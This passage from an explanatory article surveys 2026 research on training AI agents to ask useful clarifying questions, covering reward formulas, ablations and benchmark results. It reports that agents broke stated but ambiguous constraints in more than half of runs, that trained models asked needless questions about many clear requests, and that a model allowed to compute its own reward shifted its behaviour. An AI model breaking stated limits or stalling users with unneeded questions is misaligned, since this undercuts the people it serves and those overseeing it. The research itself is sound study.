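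Agents asked least about constraints. The zero in the last row is expected, since an agent can hardly respect a rule that nobody has mentioned. The results for ambiguous constraints are more worrying, because the agents had been told that a restriction existed. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited clearly secret material but described the tools for opening profiles as resources for the job. The agent had to decide whether the profiles counted as secret, which resembles deciding whether a frame counts as part of a mirror. With ambiguous constraints, agents finished most of the tasks but broke a rule in more than half of all runs and asked in only about one run in 17.

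Nobody answered the agents' questions, so some tasks went unfinished because an agent sensibly stopped to wait. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run containing a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for missing goals, 6.6 for ambiguous goals and 3.1 for ambiguous constraints. This assumes that every reply would have supplied everything missing, so the real gains would probably be smaller. The gain for ambiguous constraints is low mainly because the agents hardly ever asked questions in those tasks.

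Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The tendency to ask therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and a developer may be able to change it without retraining.

### A reward for useful questions

Developers can also train models to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that rewards a model for asking at the right time and for asking something useful.

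In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", which the company's accounts list for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and answers correctly.

The reward for each attempt has three parts:

R = F + 0.3 · IG + B

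F measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. IG, the information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped:

IG = ln P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, given the conversation without it)

A copy of the model that doesn't change during training supplies both probabilities. The researchers limit IG to between −0.5 and 2 and add up the gains if the model asks more than one question. B is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the training data mark the request as ambiguous.

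| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4 before the user's reply and 0.9 after it. Then IG is ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, which adds 0.24 to the reward.

| What the model does | F | 0.3 · IG | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.54 |
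| Asks for more context, learns nothing, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Answers directly and is right by luck | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Answers directly and is wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The model makes five attempts at each request, and training favours those that score above average, as with SWiM. The reward for information gain applies only to the question that produced it, while the other two parts of the reward apply to the whole attempt.

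The frozen copy prevents the model from influencing its own reward. The normal version asked about 87% of ambiguous requests, but when Li and colleagues let the model in training supply the probabilities instead, it asked about only 23%. Removing the bonus from the normal version lowered its rate to 17%. Removing the information gain lowered the rate only to 76%, but the answers that followed a question became less accurate.

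The trained model still asks many unnecessary questions. On its main test, it asked questions about 26% of the clear requests. Only about 16% of requests in that collection are ambiguous, so roughly 60% of the model's questions would have been about clear ones.

The bonus also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a model assigns probability a to a request being ambiguous. The expected bonus is 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) if it asks and −0.3a if it doesn't, so asking has the higher expected bonus whenever a is above one third, whether the request involves a figure in a table or a command that deletes someone's backups.

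The training data must also label which requests are ambiguous, and people can disagree about that too. Annotators who always count the frame as part of a mirror may label "cut out the mirror" as clear, and training would then penalise the model for asking about the frame.

### Information that doesn't change the decision

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward for agents that handle customer requests. Their reward measures how much an exchange raises the probability of a text describing the user's whole goal, rather than the probability of a single answer. Their simulated user had to be strict, revealing details only in response to specific, relevant questions. A more helpful user would reveal the goal in response to almost any question, and the model would learn that vague questions work.

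Across five agents, the method raised the success rate by an average of 3.7% and added an average of 0.3 steps per task. In a test with one agent, the small model that asked the questions slightly lowered the success rate before this training, from 15.4% to 14.9%, even though it asked more than four questions per task. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent succeeded in 17.8% of tasks. Rewarding questions that another model judged to be good lowered the success rate to 13.2%, so a question can seem good without helping the agent.

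Deng and colleagues let the model being trained calculate its own information gain. The same method worked badly for CIGAsk, but the tasks and models differ too much for the two results to show which approach is better in general.

An answer can also be informative without being useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline might settle the choice.

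CLEAT measures the value of a question by experiment. During training, the agent reaches some point in a task and then continues several times from there, sometimes after asking a particular question and sometimes without it. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

value = average result after asking − average result when the agent continues on its own

The difference in results between asking and not asking includes any penalty the simulated task puts on questions. It also depends on how this agent uses the answer. A question has no value if the agent ignores the reply or would have done just as well without it. A small additional model learns to predict these differences. In use, it asks the user a question when the predicted value is above zero and otherwise lets the agent continue. The agent may still ask its own questions. Because the agent changes as it learns,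 the researchers keep measuring the values throughout training.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. In a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Some of the other leads were small enough to be chance. In all six settings where the researchers tried choosing which questions to practise by information gain instead of value, the results were worse.

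In a test with missing information, even CLEAT established every necessary detail in only 35% of tasks. The additional model chooses its questions from a limited list, so the agent has to generate any others itself.

### Questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete bug reports before another model tries to fix the bugs. They first studied which details mattered most for fixing a bug and which questions a user could realistically answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually share an error message but probably can't explain the order in which the program's internal components run.

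The reward has four equally weighted parts. A set of questions scores higher if the answers aren't already in the report, if the questions are specific to this bug, if the user could answer them, and if they ask for the details that matter most. The parts are scored in this order, and a set that does badly on one gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise a model could score well by asking about details already in the report, which are easy for anyone to answer.

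| Who asked | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the "could answer" part | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well, differing by three bugs out of 250, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Without the reward for questions the user could answer, asking was hardly better than asking nothing. The researchers think questions without useful answers also clutter the text the repairing model has to read. For one bug where GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable, CLARITI asked none.

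### When the user hasn't decided

A language model played the user in *LHAW*, CIGAsk, CLEAT, CLARITI and the information-gain method. It knew the full request or the intended goal, so the agent had something definite to find out. Real users can be impatient, misread a question or change their minds. The CLEAT paper says its method still needs testing with real people, and Li and colleagues say the same of theirs.

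These tests also contain few questions about what belongs to an object. The ambiguous constraints in AM-Bench come closest, but they concern files and tools. CoDraw shows how people ask for clarification of visual instructions, but not how well current models would. Madureira and Schlangen mention earlier work with robots, including a 2013 study in which Deits and colleagues compared questions a robot could ask about an ambiguous phrase in a command. They also cite Jackson and Williams's finding that a robot can seem willing to carry out a command when it asks for clarification, which may matter when the command is harmful.

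A test of extent would need a different kind of user, one who may not have decided what the object includes. For example, someone who wants a mirror cut out of a photograph may never have thought about the frame. If the agent asks whether "the mirror" includes the frame, the user has to decide on the spot and may change their mind after seeing the result. The formula for the value of a question assumes that an answer reveals what the user already wanted, so it could overstate the value of asking about the frame.

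The agent may do better to ask what the picture is for. A user who has never considered whether a mirror includes its frame will usually know whether they want to sell the whole thing or order new glass.
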